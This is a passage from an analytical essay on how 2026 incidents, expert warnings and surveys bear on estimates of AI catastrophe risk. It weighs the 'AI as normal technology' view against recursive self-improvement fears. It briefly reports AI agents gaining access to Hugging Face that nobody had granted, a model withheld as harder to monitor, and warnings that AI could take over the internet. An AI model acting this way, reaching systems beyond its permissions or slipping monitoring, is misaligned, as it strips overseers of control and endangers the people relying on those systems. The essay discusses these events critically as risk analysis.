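In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Daryl Flack of Avella Security warns against treating demonstrations in controlled conditions as evidence that AI is about to operate at scale "beyond human control". In the same article, Mark Molyneux of the data-protection company Commvault points to physical barriers, since an AI agent can't simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Both work for firms that sell security services, but their points are reasonable. Flack's applies less well to Hugging Face, where conditions were evidently not controlled. Molyneux's is stronger for nuclear weapons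 than for a cyberattack on a power grid.

How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on what that person had expected, so two sensible people could draw very different conclusions from the same incident. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives an eventual catastrophe a 2% chance and thinks such incidents are 90% likely in a world heading for one. If she also thinks they are 60% likely in a safe world, because new technology often malfunctions, seeing one should raise her estimate only to about 3%. If she had thought they were just 10% likely in a safe world, her estimate should rise to about 16%.

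### The warnings of September

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of AI development. He wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes all three events and explains why he is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

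Hubinger's estimate is at least twice the LEAP panel's median expert forecast of 5% for a rapid-progress catastrophe by 2050, although he was talking about a much worse outcome and a shorter period. He may know things that most of the panel doesn't, because people inside AI companies see systems before anyone else. But those who speak out are probably more worried than their colleagues, and a few statements can't show what the typical employee believes. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had already found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

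Much of the fear was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then helps build the next. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the worry that this could produce extremely powerful systems before people understand them. If so, the warning events that some LEAP forecasters rely on might come too late or too close together to help.

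Two decisions in 2026 give some support to forecasters who expect society to react before a disaster gets very large. On 12 June, before the incidents came to light, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was harder to monitor than earlier models, according to ITPro. But the government's suspension came after the models' release, and OpenAI could reverse its decision.

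### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, had argued against this way of thinking in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy but took decades to do so. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace because hospitals and power companies take years to change how they work, even if models improve in months. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

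They also distinguish intelligence from power. Even a very intelligent AI system can do great damage only if it has access to something important, and they expect people to keep AI away from important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They therefore consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative. They take accidents and misuse more seriously, but would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who can develop powerful models. For instance, an email filter blocks a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

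In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They may soon be wrong about forecasting, if they aren't already. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. In the British experiment, Claude raised donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against one's own interests, so the experiment does not refute their prediction about persuasion.

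The summer's incidents are a problem for the argument about power, since nobody had granted the agents access to Hugging Face. Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that these were ordinary security failures, which better isolation, fewer permissions and closer monitoring can fix. That seems right for these incidents, but they can't settle the main dispute, which is whether such remedies will keep working as AI systems get better at finding ways around them.

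In November 2026, Kapoor acknowledged that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years, because defences take time to adapt, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. This is consistent with the essay as long as the advantage is temporary. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, objected that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She was more worried about somebody using unreliable AI models to help run nuclear systems. Bengio, by contrast, wanted to slow down the most advanced AI development so that society could prepare.

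Khlaaf's example shows that a researcher can reject talk of extinction and still expect large harms. It also suggests a weakness in the normal-technology argument, which depends on institutions being careful in the places where she fears they won't be.

### Surveys fielded around and after the incidents

Expert surveys fielded since July 2026 are small, and none repeats the earlier questions closely enough to show whether the incidents changed researchers' minds. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives their answers on the biggest risk of the next ten years:

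| Biggest risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| People misusing AI, for example for cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation | 37.9% |
| Structural effects, such as concentrated power and weakened institutions | 28.2% |
| Misaligned AI systems | 20.4% |

Misuse was chosen by 18 more people than misalignment, which is probably too large a gap to be chance. It was chosen by only ten more people than structural effects, which could easily be chance. The result also can't be used to rank persuasion against mass death, because respondents who feared propaganda and those who feared an engineered plague would both have chosen misuse.

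More than four in ten of the researchers surveyed gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In December 2024, 51% of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Opinion doesn't seem to have become dramatically more pessimistic, but the samples and questions differed too much for a proper comparison.

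Nearly two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents also found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. This result is weaker than it sounds because "plausible" is vague and the question assumes such a system. About 26% thought such systems already exist.

A larger group worried about misuse comes from the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Respondents most often chose adversarial misuse of AI as a threat to US national security, with 72% ranking it in their top three, and automated disinformation came second. Hostile governments and their propaganda unsurprisingly ranked high, since a question about one country's security naturally draws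 attention to its enemies.

On 10 September, after the incidents, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four of the most capable AI models how likely it was that a catastrophe with AI as the immediate cause would kill at least 10% of humanity. Their median forecasts were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the human experts' forecasts from May and June. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The incidents may have raised these numbers, but the models might have given the same answers in May. As with superforecasters, the models' success on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

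The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, from November 2026, reports that their answers varied widely. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said too little is known to give any number.
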